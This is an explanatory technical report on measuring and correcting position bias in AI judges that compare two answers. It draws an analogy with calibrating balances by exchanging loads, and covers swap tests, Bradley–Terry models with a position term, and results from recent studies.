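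| Comparison | A | B | C | D | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in 1, B in 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A in 1, C in 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A in 2, B in 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the numbers for the weights are the same as those for the positions. As long as A stays in position 1, B in position 2 and so on, they match in every row, and no amount of data can separate the mass of A from the error of position 1. In the third row, A and B have moved, so the two sets of numbers differ and the equations can be solved.

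Because comparisons measure only differences, Malengo and Torchio had to fix two values first. They took the mass of A from an earlier calibration and set the error of position 1 to zero. They then found the remaining values by weighted least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared residuals, giving more weight to more precise measurements.

### The 10 kg test

Malengo and Torchio tried this on a comparator with four positions, using four 10 kg weights. The instrument's resolution was 0.010 mg, a billionth of the load, and its readings repeated to within 0.020 mg. They measured the differences between all six pairs of weights, then moved every weight to the next position and measured again. They repeated this until each weight had been in each position, which gave 24 differences.

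The table shows what they found for A and B. The last column subtracts the estimated position errors from the measured difference.

| Position of A | Position of B | Measured A − B (mg) | Effect of positions (mg) | Corrected A − B (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.066 | −0.041 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.146 | 0.042 | 0.104 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.090 | −0.024 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.134 | 0.023 | 0.111 |

The measured difference between the same two weights was more than twice as large in one placement as in another. Most of this variation came from positions 2 and 4, whose errors relative to position 1 were 0.041 and 0.023 mg. Position 3 had almost no error relative to position 1. The largest difference between any two positions was 0.042 mg, about four times the resolution.

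Without a correction, the mass calculated for a weight varied by up to 0.080 mg from one placement to another. When Malengo and Torchio applied the corrections to each placement separately, every mass was within 0.009 mg of the value from the combined data. The correction raised the uncertainty of a measured difference only slightly, from 0.012 to 0.013 mg.

These errors matter mainly for comparing the weights with each other. The mass of A was uncertain by 0.265 mg, more than six times the largest position error, and this uncertainty carries over to the other three weights. It comes mostly from uncertainty in the internationally agreed value of the kilogram.

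### Why repetition did not expose the error

When Malengo and Torchio analysed the four placements separately and ignored position errors, the residuals had a standard deviation of no more than 0.006 mg, which is less than the resolution. An operator who had used only the first placement would have seen excellent agreement but reported a value for B that was 0.041 mg too high.

The six differences in a placement can be checked against each other, but this check does not detect position errors. In the first placement, A − B was 0.066 mg and B − C was −14.854 mg, so A − C should have been −14.788 mg. The measured value was −14.782 mg. The two values agree closely because position errors add up in the same way as masses. The error between positions 1 and 2 plus the error between 2 and 3 equals the error between 1 and 3. The calculation therefore gives a precise result for A and position 1 combined,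 but cannot separate the two.

Repeating the first placement would have kept A in position 1, so the error appeared only when the weights moved.

### Testing whether the errors simply add

Moving the weights also lets laboratories test the assumption that each position has the same error whichever weight is on it. This could be false. For example, a taller weight might tilt the pan more than a shorter one, and so have a different error in the same position. The assumption could also fail for an AI judge, whose bias towards a slot may depend on which answers it is comparing.

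To test whether a position error is stable, laboratories check whether the residuals grow when the placements are combined. Malengo and Torchio fitted one set of masses and position errors to all 24 differences with a standard deviation of 0.006 mg, about the same as for a single placement. They concluded that their model was correct, but warned against averaging over positions without such a check, because other factors could also affect the differences.

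The test rules out large departures from the model, but not ones as small as the resolution. If C had an extra error of 0.05 mg in position 2 only, no combination of four masses and four position errors could reproduce it, and the standard deviation of the residuals would rise to about 0.016 mg. An extra error of 0.01 mg would raise the standard deviation only to about 0.007 mg, which would be easy to miss.

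Malengo and Torchio also found that using only the last two of the four placements, which halves the measurements, gave masses within 0.004 mg of the full results. But two placements cannot test the model. Each placement supplies three independent differences, so two supply six, and there are six unknowns (three masses and three position errors). Some set of position errors will therefore fit the data whether or not the model is true. Four placements supply twelve independent differences for the same six unknowns, which leaves six to test the model. A laboratory could reasonably use all four placements when it first examines a comparator and two for later checks.

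Laboratories need later checks because the test provides little evidence of how long the corrections remain valid. Malengo and Torchio calculated and verified the corrections with the same measurements, and in their example they assumed that the position errors do not change over time. For routine use, they recommend measuring the errors periodically, setting the interval by how much the errors changed between previous checks, and adding an allowance for that change to the uncertainty.

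## What does swapping the answers show about AI judges?

Swapping two answers and running an AI judge again shows whether the verdict depends on their order. Repeating this over many pairs also shows which position the judge favours and how often its verdict changes. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges. The most consistent gave the same verdict in both orders 87% of the time, and the least consistent did so 31% of the time.

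An AI judge can change its verdict even when the answers stay in the same order, so a swap alone doesn't show why a verdict changed. A researcher has to run the judge several times in each order to separate the effect of the order from this variation.

### The swap test

Call the two answers X and Y, since the letters A and B usually label the slots. The test has four steps:

1. Put X in the first slot and Y in the second, and record whether the judge prefers the first, the second or neither.
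2. Exchange the answers, leave the rest of the prompt as it was, and record the verdict again.
3. Translate both verdicts from slots into answers. "First" means X in the first run and Y in the second.
4. Compare the two translated verdicts.

If the judge gives probabilities, the third step is a subtraction. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains that if the judge gives probability p to the answer in the first slot after the swap, the answer that was originally there gets 1 − p. If X gets 70% when X comes first and Y gets 60% when Y comes first, then X gets 40% in the second slot, so moving there lowered its probability by 30 percentage points.

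The judge can give three verdicts in each order, so there are nine possible results. The last column gives the average lean towards the first slot, where a preference for the first slot counts as +1, a preference for the second as −1 and a tie as 0.

| X first, Y second | Y first, X second | Meaning | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Second | X wins both times | 0 |
| Second | First | Y wins both times | 0 |
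| Tie | Tie | A tie both times | 0 |
| First | First | The first slot wins both times | +1 |
| First | Tie | X wins only when it is first | +½ |
| Tie | First | Y wins only when it is first | +½ |
| Second | Second | The second slot wins both times | −1 |
| Second | Tie | Y wins only when it is second | −½ |
| Tie | Second | X wins only when it is second | −½ |

The first three results are consistent and the other six are not. A judge that must pick a winner can produce only four of the nine: X twice, Y twice, the first slot twice or the second slot twice.

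The order of the answers can affect a judge even when it picks the same one both times. A balance with unequal arms still tips towards a much heavier load, whichever pan holds it. Similarly, a judge might give answer X a 95% chance when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. X would usually win both times, and the difference would show only in the probabilities.

Swapping the answers doubles the number of runs. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tries to avoid the second run by predicting, from a model's internal activity during the first, whether its preferred answer would change. The researchers still needed both runs to find out which verdicts changed.

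### Position consistency and position score

Researchers summarise the results for many pairs in several ways. Position consistency is the share of pairs with a consistent result. The position score is the average of the last column in the table, so it runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the second slot to +1 for one that always picks the first. It is also useful to report how often each slot wins both times.

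Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs. It gives consistent verdicts on 70, picks the first slot both times on 15 and picks the second both times on 5. On 8 pairs it picks the first slot in one order and calls a tie in the other, and on the last 2 it does the same with the second slot. Its position consistency is 70%, and its position score is (15 − 5 + 4 − 1)/100, or +0.13.

The position score corresponds to half the sum of a balance's two pointer readings, which gives the balance's fault. But verdicts are much coarser than pointer readings, since they have only three possible values.

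Position consistency doesn't show which slot the judge favours. The position score does, but preferences for opposite slots cancel out. For example, a judge that picks the first slot both times on half of the pairs and the second slot both times on the other half has a position score of 0, even though its consistency is 0%.

Ties also affect the figures. A judge that calls every pair a tie is useless, yet it has perfect consistency and a position score of 0. A judge that chooses at random is consistent on half of the pairs if it has to name a winner, but on only a third if it can also call a tie and does so as often as it picks either slot. Consistency figures are therefore hard to compare between studies that treat ties differently.

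### Telling a position effect from noise

Suppose a judge picks answer X 80% of the time, whichever slot X is in. Two runs would disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of the time. On pairs like this, a swap test would show only 68% consistency even though the order makes no difference. Two runs in the same order would also agree 68% of the time.

This suggests comparing the agreement between orders with the agreement between repeated runs in one order. If the judge picks X with probability p₁ when X is first and p₂ when it is second, and the runs are independent, then

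agreement within an order − agreement between orders = (p₁ − p₂)²

The first term is the average for the two orders. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.5, repeated runs in the same order agree 66% of the time on average, and runs in different orders agree 50% of the time. The gap, 0.16, is the square of the difference between p₁ and p₂, which is 0.4. Because squares are never negative, position effects that favour different slots on different pairs don't cancel in this comparison, although they do in the position score.

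Even without repeated runs, if one slot wins both times clearly more often than the other, that indicates the judge leans towards it. If the order had no effect, noise would make each slot win both times about equally often, at 16% each in the example above. Equal shares are harder to interpret, because they could come from noise or from position effects that differ between pairs.

In *MEDit-Bench*, Ogata, Pang and colleagues (2026) repeated an AI judge's comparisons both in the same order and with the order swapped. The judge, a Gemini model, compared two edits of the same video, one by a professional editor and one by an AI model, and picked the one that better conveyed a given message. The human edit won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. Three runs in the same order agreed 83–87% of the time.

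The first slot won 55.6% of comparisons in one order and 79.8% in the other. These add up to 135.4%, so the first slot must have won both times for at least 35.4% of the pairs. The judge therefore picked the same answer in both orders at most 64.6% of the time, well below its agreement between repeated runs. Its verdicts were fairly stable across those runs, but much of that stability came from a preference for the first slot.

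Testing the AI judge with the edits in only one order would have been badly misleading. People in the same study preferred the human edit to the AI edit in 56.7% of their first choices. The judge preferred the human edit 55.6% of the time when it was shown first, so using only that order would have made the judge seem to agree closely with people.

Repeated runs isolate noise only if the answers stay in the same order. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two judges 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for the same pair. But Yagubyan randomised the order from run to run, so this figure combines noise with any position effect.

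In the same experiment, verdicts varied much more for some pairs than for others. For half of the pairs, no more than about 5% of the verdicts differed from the most common one, but for one pair 56% did. Setting the model to choose its most probable words reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it. Noise levels also differed between judges, by a factor of about 40 in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), so a researcher can't assume that one judge's noise level applies to another.

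Repeated runs can also improve the estimate of consistency. *Language Model Council* (2024) ran each judge ten times in each order, using two slightly different wordings of the prompt. Comparing each of the ten verdicts in one order with each of the ten in the other gives 100 comparisons from 20 runs. These comparisons are not independent, so they provide less information than 100 separate swap tests.

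### The first demonstrations

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 82.5% when they came second. Anyone using this judge could have made either model win by choosing the order.

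GPT-4 had the opposite bias, favoring the first answer. It picked Vicuna as the winner 51.3% of the time when Vicuna's answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. Swapping the order changed ChatGPT's verdict on 66 of the 80 questions and GPT-4's on 37. When Vicuna's opponent was Alpaca-13B, which it beat easily, GPT-4's verdict changed on only 4 questions, an early sign that position matters most when the answers are close in quality.

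To get similar answers, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, with some randomness in its choice of words. They then asked three judges to compare the two answers. GPT-4 was consistent on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first on 75.0% of the pairs. Similar answers make a position effect easy to detect, but judges are less consistent on them than they would be on a typical mix of answers.

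Shi and colleagues extended this work to 15 judges, 22 tasks and answers from about 40 models, with more than 150,000 evaluations. Besides position consistency, they reported a measure called preference fairness. The main part of its formula reduces to the number of pairs that lean towards the second slot minus the number that lean towards the first. After scaling, it runs from −1 (always first) to +1 (always second). This is the position score with the sign reversed, except that a result with one tie counts in full instead of half.

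When Claude 3 Haiku judged a set of software development tasks repeatedly in the same order, its most common verdict made up 90% of its verdicts on average. Yet its verdicts were consistent between orders on only 23% of the pairs. Its preference fairness was +0.75, so it leaned towards the second slot on about 76% of the pairs and towards the first on about 1%. On the same tasks, GPT-4 was slightly more stable across repeated runs, at 97%, and far more consistent between orders, at 83%.

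A result from the same study shows why researchers should also report failed runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash had a consistency of 92% on the software tasks, higher than any other judge, but it failed to return a usable verdict 96% of the time. The 92% therefore covers only the few comparisons it completed.

### PRIMEAPE

Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, the judge chose a winner or a tie on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The table shows six of the judges and the average for all twelve. The column for one tie is 100 minus the sum of the other three percentages.

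| Judge | Position score | Consistent | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Tie in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 31.1% | 45.7% | 3.5% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.16 | 67.0% | 22.1% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.01 | 86.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 87.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 68.1% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 21.3% |
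| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 9.7% |
| Average of all twelve | +0.14 | 64.8% | 15.0% | 4.2% | 16.0% |

On average, the judges chose the first slot in both orders more than three times as often as they chose the second in both, an imbalance too large to come from noise alone. But the judges differed. Seven of the twelve, mostly small or older models, had position scores from +0.13 to +0.48, while the other five were between −0.07 and +0.01.

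An AI judge can have a position score near zero and still change its verdicts when the answers are swapped. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B had almost the same position score, and neither leaned much towards one slot on average. But swapping the answers changed 12.6% of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts and 31.9% of Qwen3-32B's.

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B were about equally consistent, but they were inconsistent in different ways. When GPT-4o-mini was inconsistent, it usually reversed its choice completely, picking the same slot both times in 28.8% of all cases. Qwen3-32B did this in only 10.6%, and more often moved between a win and a tie. A complete reversal is more serious because the winner then depends entirely on which answer comes first.

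Mikhailov and colleagues ran each judge only once in each order, so it's impossible to tell from their data how many of Qwen3-32B's changes come from noise. Some may come from position effects that favour the first slot on some pairs and the second on others. The figures also cover only cases where the judge returned a usable verdict in both orders. The stronger judges almost always did, but Phi-4-mini did so only 54.6% of the time.

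### Other recent measurements

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the position effect in log-odds. They built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements and ran fifteen judges on every pair in both orders, which takes 870 runs per judge for each set. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model that adds a constant, the position term, to the log-odds that the answer in the first slot wins. A positive term means the judge favours the first slot.

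The terms ranged from −2.40 to +1.74. The table shows some of them as the probability that the answer in the first slot wins when the judge would otherwise rate the two answers equally.

| Judge | Position term | First slot wins between equals | Sets of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | 8% | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | 30% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | +0.01 | 50% | 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.95 | 72% | 3 |
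| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.36 | 80% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.42 | 81% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | +1.74 | 85% | 5 |

Ten judges had positive terms and five had negative ones. Some of the strongest judges had large terms, though the evidence for those terms is limited. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, comes from a single set of answers.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) seems to contradict these results. It reports how far the first slot's share of wins was from 50%, averaged over both orders. The gap was only 1.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. The largest gap was 19.2 points, for the small model Qwen 3 8B.

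The two studies used different pairs and also measured different things. A position term describes the effect of order when two answers are equally good, whereas a share of wins also includes pairs with an obvious winner. Suppose a judge with no position effect would pick answer X 99% of the time. A position term of 1.42 would raise this to 99.8% when X is first and lower it to 96% when X is second, so the verdict would rarely change. A judge can have a large position term and still give almost balanced verdicts if the pairs are mostly easy.

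Newer or more capable models don't always have smaller position effects. *Reliability without Validity* predicted that three models that reason before answering, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would all be within 5 points of balance. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was, at 3.8. But in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tested eight judges on answers containing advertising, GPT-5.4 was the only judge whose estimated lean was statistically compatible with zero in both versions of the test. Most of the others favoured the second answer shown, while Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first.

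The favoured slot can also differ between studies of the same judge. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first slot in *PRIMEAPE* but the second in Xu and colleagues' experiment and in *BayesJudge*, where the judges compared summaries. In *BayesJudge*, it chose the second slot in both orders on 273 pairs and the first on only 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs and the first on 1 in the same test, yet Xu and colleagues estimated its position term at +0.05, which is almost neutral.

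Because of these differences, a published position score is a poor guide to how the same model will behave with another prompt and other answers. A balance also needs a new check after someone moves it, but the same arm usually stays longer whatever the operator weighs. Anyone who relies on a judge should run the swap test on a sample of the pairs they want to compare.

### Order or label?

A typical swap changes both an answer's position and its label, such as "Assistant A", so a judge that seems to favour the first position may instead favour the letter A.

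A researcher can separate the two effects by adding two prompts in which the first answer is labelled B. The table shows what would help X in each prompt if a judge favoured both the first slot and the letter A.

| Answer in the first slot | Label of the first slot | What helps X |
|---|---|---|
| X | A | Order and label |
| Y | A | Neither |
| X | B | Order only |
| Y | B | Label only |

An ordinary swap test uses only the first two prompts, so it measures the combined effect of order and label. The last two prompts pair each position with the opposite label.

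Zheng and colleagues exchanged the assistants' names in the prompt and repeated their swap test. Claude-v1 had favoured the first slot on 75.0% of the pairs and the second on none. With the names exchanged, it favoured the first slot on 11.2% and the second, now called "Assistant A", on 28.7%. They concluded that Claude-v1 was biased towards the name as well as the position.

We can estimate the size of each effect by adding and subtracting, as with the two readings of a balance. Claude-v1's net lean towards the first slot was 75.0 points with the usual names and −17.5 points with the names exchanged. If the effects add, the first figure is order plus label and the second is order minus label. Half their sum gives about 29 points for order, and half their difference gives about 46 points for the label. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives about 24 points for order and 1 for the label. These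 are rough estimates, because effects on percentages don't add exactly, especially when they are this large.

Labels seem to matter less in a more recent experiment. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested models choosing between lettered options, not judging two answers. Changing which letter stood for which option had no effect, while the option listed first gained 2.1 percentage points on average. Order effects were generally small, but GPT-5-mini showed one of up to 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no.

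Researchers who describe a swap should say what happened to the labels. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), three LLMs compared two business models in both orders, using the labels A and B each time, and all three showed some dependence on order. Such a test isolates the effect of order if each label moves with its text, but it measures order and label together if each label stays with its slot.

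The distinction between slot and label matters for finding the cause of a bias, but less for cancelling it. In an ordinary swap, each answer appears once in the first slot with the label A and once in the second with the label B. If the combined effect of slot and label is the same both times, it affects both answers equally over the two runs. Exchanging the loads on a balance similarly cancels its fault without showing whether the arms or the pans caused it.

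## Under what model does the swap correct a judge as it corrects a balance?

Swapping two answers exactly corrects an AI judge's position bias if the first slot multiplies an answer's odds of winning by the same factor, whichever answer is in it. The slot then acts like the longer arm of a balance, and the geometric mean of an answer's odds in the two orders gives its odds without the position effect. Many researchers average the two probabilities instead. The average still identifies the answer the judge prefers, but makes the preference look weaker than it is.

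Both methods need probabilities. If the judge returns only a verdict, a researcher has to estimate the position effect from many pairs.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength, and the probability that X beats Y is

strength of X ÷ (strength of X + strength of Y)

The odds are therefore the ratio of the two strengths. If X has a strength of 3 and Y has a strength of 2, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and X wins 60% of the time. Strengths of 30 and 20 would give the same odds.

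Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), which uses the model to place texts on a scale, defines an item's score as the logarithm of its strength. Then

log-odds that X beats Y = score of X − score of Y

The model assumes that one score per answer is enough to explain every comparison. If X beats Y at odds of 3 to 1 and Y beats Z at 3 to 1, then X must beat Z at 9 to 1. The log odds add up as differences in mass do.

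### Adding an order effect

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, point out that tasters may prefer a sample simply because they try it first, and that sports teams win more often at home. In 1977 Davidson and Beaver extended the model to cover such cases by multiplying the strength of whichever competitor comes first by a constant, γ. If X is first, its probability of winning becomes

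γ × strength of X ÷ (γ × strength of X + strength of Y)

If γ is 1, the order has no effect. If γ is 3, being first triples an answer's odds of being picked, so the judge picks the first of two equally good answers 75% of the time.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, apply this model to AI judges, with a separate position effect for each judge. Let d be the score of X minus the score of Y, and let b be the logarithm of γ. The log-odds that X wins are then

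X first: L₁ = d + b

X second: L₂ = d − b

The position term b is positive when a judge favours the first slot and negative when it favours the second. Xu and colleagues estimated b for fifteen judges.

The order effect is easy to include in a Bradley–Terry model. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes a free statistical package that offers it as an option. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes a Bradley–Terry model with a position term, in place of average win rates, in its minimum requirements for evaluation by comparison. *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task* (2026) shows how to report the results by estimating the position effect along with the methods' scores, then calculating the win rates from the scores alone.

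### Half the sum and half the difference

Adding the two equations cancels b, and subtracting them cancels d:

d = (L₁ + L₂)/2

b = (L₁ − L₂)/2

Half the sum of the log-odds L₁ and L₂ is the judge's preference between the answers, and half their difference is the position effect. On a balance with a pointer, half the difference between the two readings reflects the difference in weight, and half their sum reflects the balance's bias. The roles are reversed because the pointer always shows the left side relative to the right, whereas L₁ and L₂ both refer to answer X.

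*BayesJudge* proves the same result in different notation. It writes the log-odds as 2θ + 2β and 2θ − 2β, so it divides by 4 instead of 2, and b is twice its β. Its proof also covers judges that can call a tie. In its model, ties take probability from both answers in proportion, so they don't change the odds of one answer against the other. If a judge gives X 45%, Y 30% and a tie 25%, the odds of X against Y are 45 to 30, or 1.5 to 1.

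A single order isn't enough to find d and b, because adding any amount to one and subtracting it from the other leaves the probability unchanged.

### The match with unequal arms

A judge's odds follow the same equations as the readings of a balance whose arms have the ratio r.

| | Balance with unequal arms | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity sought | Weight W | Odds without a position effect, Q |
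| First reading | W × r | Q × γ |
| Reading after the exchange | W ÷ r | Q ÷ γ |
| Geometric mean of the readings | W | Q |
| First reading ÷ second reading | r² | γ² |

Suppose a judge would prefer X 60% of the time if order had no effect, and coming first triples an answer's odds of being preferred. X's odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5 when it comes first, a probability of 81.8%, and fall to 0.5 when it comes second, a probability of 33.3%. The table shows four ways of combining these two results.

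| Method | X first | X second | Combined | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the log-odds | 1.50 | −0.69 | 0.41 | 60.0% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 60.0% |
| Arithmetic mean of the odds | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 71.4% |
| Mean of the probabilities | 81.8% | 33.3% | 57.6% | 57.6% |

The first two methods are the same calculation on different scales, and both are exact.

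The arithmetic mean of the odds is too high because tripling a number adds more than dividing it by three takes away, which is also why the tea trader gave away too much tea. The method is also inconsistent, because it makes X and Y each more likely than not to beat the other. The odds of Y are 2 when Y comes first and 0.22 when it comes second, so their arithmetic mean is 1.11, which gives Y a 52.6% chance of winning.

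### Averaging the probabilities

The mean of the probabilities has no such contradiction, since the figures for X and Y always add up to 100%. It is also the obvious choice. *Who can we trust?*, for example, averages the probabilities from the two orders before fitting a Bradley–Terry model.

Cai and colleagues proved that, if b is constant, the average always favours the same answer as the judge's underlying preference but is closer to 50%. In the example, X's underlying 60% rises by 21.8 percentage points when X is first and falls by 26.7 when it is second. The two changes are equal in log-odds, but the same change in log-odds moves a probability less as it approaches 100%, so the average is too low.

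Their formula gives the size of the error. Let p be the judge's probability of preferring X without a position effect. Then

average − ½ = (p − ½) × (1 − t²) ÷ (1 − u²t²)

Here u is X's probability of winning minus its probability of losing when position has no effect, and t is the same difference for the first slot when the answers are equally good. In the example, u is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, and t is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. The last factor is then 0.75/0.99, or about 0.76, which shrinks X's lead over 50% from 10 points to 7.6.

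The factor is always positive, so the average never crosses 50% and the winner stays the same. The factor is below 1 whenever the judge has a position effect. The table shows the averages for three preferences and three strengths of position effect.

| First slot wins between equals | True preference 60% | True preference 75% | True preference 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (odds × 1.5) | 59.6% | 74.2% | 89.4% |
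| 75% (odds × 3) | 57.6% | 70.0% | 85.7% |
| 90% (odds × 9) | 53.7% | 60.7% | 74.4% |

Averaging the two orders changes the measured preference by less than one percentage point when the position effect is weak, but when the effect is strong, it can make a judge that clearly prefers one answer seem almost undecided.

Many cases are closer to the first row. The judge in the earlier example gives X 70% when X comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 55.0% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 55.5%, a difference that would affect few decisions.

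Averaging probabilities even has an advantage when they are close to 0% or 100%, where a tiny error greatly changes the log-odds. Suppose a judge gives X 99.9% when it comes first and 1% when it comes second. The geometric mean of the odds puts the preference at 76%. If the first figure were 99.99%, the result would be 91%. The average of the probabilities would stay at about 50%, which is too cautious but doesn't depend on the fourth digit of the judge's probability. Neither method gives a good measurement when the position effect is this strong.

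### Why the averages do not fit one set of scores

Cai and colleagues' second result is that if a judge compares three or more answers with each other and b is not zero, generally no set of scores has differences that match all the averaged probabilities.

Preferences among three answers are perfectly consistent if X beats Y at 3 to 1, Y beats Z at 3 to 1 and X beats Z at 9 to 1. If the first slot triples an answer's odds, averaging over both orders gives 70% for X against Y, 70% for Y against Z and 85.7% for X against Z. But scores that match the first two averages imply only 84.5% for the third.

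The mismatch arises because averaging shrinks close contests more than one-sided ones. Anyone checking whether the averages fit together could therefore mistake an effect of the averaging for inconsistency in the judge's preferences. The geometric means of the odds are 3, 3 and 9, so they pass the check.

In this example the mismatch is just over one percentage point. It grows to about four points if the first slot multiplies the odds by nine. Cai and colleagues themselves caution that their proof rules out an exact fit but doesn't imply a large error. When b is small, the log-odds of the average are approximately

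d − (b²/2) × tanh(d/2)

For closely matched answers, this is about d × (1 − b²/4). If b is 0.2, the scores shrink by about 1%. Shrinking every score by the same proportion doesn't change a ranking, so averaging is nearly harmless for one judge with a small position effect.

The shrinkage matters more when a researcher combines several judges, because it differs between them. *OSCAR* examines models that estimate each judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its log-odds respond to a difference in quality, which researchers use to decide which judges to trust. It independently derives the same shrinkage factor, 1 − t², for answers of nearly equal quality. If a judge picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, t is 0.8, and averaging the two orders makes the judge look 36% as sensitive as it is.

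To test this on real judges, *OSCAR* estimated the answers' scores and the judges' position effects from 594 questions. It then used 198 other questions to estimate each judge's sensitivity twice, with and without the position effect. For the 15 judges with usable estimates, the ratio of the two sensitivities had a correlation of 0.99 with the predicted factor on a logarithmic scale. The sensitivity of Llama-4-Scout, for example, rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when the estimate included its position effect.

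Averaging the two orders left the median judge at 93% of the sensitivity estimated with a position term, but left gemma-3n-E4B at 71% and Llama-4-Scout at 54%. A researcher who discarded judges with low sensitivity after averaging might therefore drop one that distinguishes good answers from bad ones fairly well but strongly favours one position. Unlike a poor judge, such a judge can still be useful once the model includes a position term.

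### When the judge returns only a verdict

Many judges return only a letter, so there are no log-odds to add and subtract. Treating a single verdict as a probability of 0% or 100% would make the log-odds infinite.

A researcher can run the judge many times in each order and estimate the probability from the share of wins. If b is the same for every pair, the researcher can instead estimate b from many pairs, running each pair once in each order.

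Return to the judge that prefers X 60% of the time and triples the odds of the first slot. If it compares 100 such pairs once in each order, and the runs are independent, the expected results are:

| Result | Probability | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First slot wins both times | 0.818 × 0.667 | 55 |
| Second slot wins both times | 0.182 × 0.333 | 6 |
| X wins both times | 0.818 × 0.333 | 27 |
| Y wins both times | 0.182 × 0.667 | 12 |

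Before rounding, the first slot wins both times exactly nine times as often as the second. Nine is the square of γ, and the preference for X has dropped out. In general, if X wins with probability p₁ when first and p₂ when second, the ratio is

p₁(1 − p₂) ÷ (1 − p₁)p₂ = (odds of X when first) ÷ (odds of X when second) = γ²

Because the preference cancels, a researcher can add up the counts from pairs with quite different preferences and estimate b as

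b = ½ × ln(pairs on which the first slot wins both times ÷ pairs on which the second slot does)

*OSCAR* estimates b with a general version of this method that also handles repeated runs. Pairs on which the judge always chose the same answer contribute nothing to the estimate. Of 4,201 sets of swapped comparisons, 2,635 were informative.

We can compare the short formula's results with the estimates in *BayesJudge*, which come from a more complex model that also uses ties and human ratings. The last column is twice that model's β.

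| Judge | First slot both times | Second slot both times | b from the counts | b from *BayesJudge* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −1.16 | −1.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −3.34 | −4.70 |

The two methods agree well for the first two judges. For GPT-4o-mini, 300 informative pairs give b a standard error of about 0.1. The estimates for Claude Haiku 4.5 are far apart because they depend heavily on a single pair. With two such pairs instead of one, the formula would give −2.99, and with none it would give minus infinity.

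Infinite estimates are a known problem with this family of models. Butler and Whelan explain that the usual fitting procedures converge slowly or not at all when the best estimate is infinite, and they give a way to detect such cases beforehand. *OSCAR* adds a standard statistical correction that keeps b finite.

A finite estimate can still be far off when the position effect is strong. *BayesJudge* tested its method on simulated verdicts from a judge with a β of 2.0 and estimated 1.40. The simulated first slot multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 55, while the estimate implies a factor of about 16. The method assumes that preferences and position effects are probably moderate, which may have pulled the estimate down.

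Knowing b also doesn't supply information that the verdicts don't contain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first slot in more than 99% of the swapped comparisons that *OSCAR* analysed. When the statistical model included this position effect, the judge's estimated sensitivity to quality was zero. A balance whose pointer always rests against the end of the scale has the same problem, because the operator can't read the difference in weight.

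For the same reason, we can learn little from a judge's two verdicts about how strongly it prefers one answer. If the judge picks X both times, X is probably ahead, but by an unknown amount. Researchers therefore usually use many questions to estimate scores for the models that wrote the answers. As Butler and Whelan explain, the fitting procedure chooses the scores and γ so that the expected number of wins matches the actual number, both for each competitor and for the first position. The scores describe how the models compare on average, not how good any particular answer is.

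### Does the slot really multiply the odds?

One swap can't test the model, because whatever the two probabilities are, some values of d and b fit them, even if position affects the judge differently than the model assumes.

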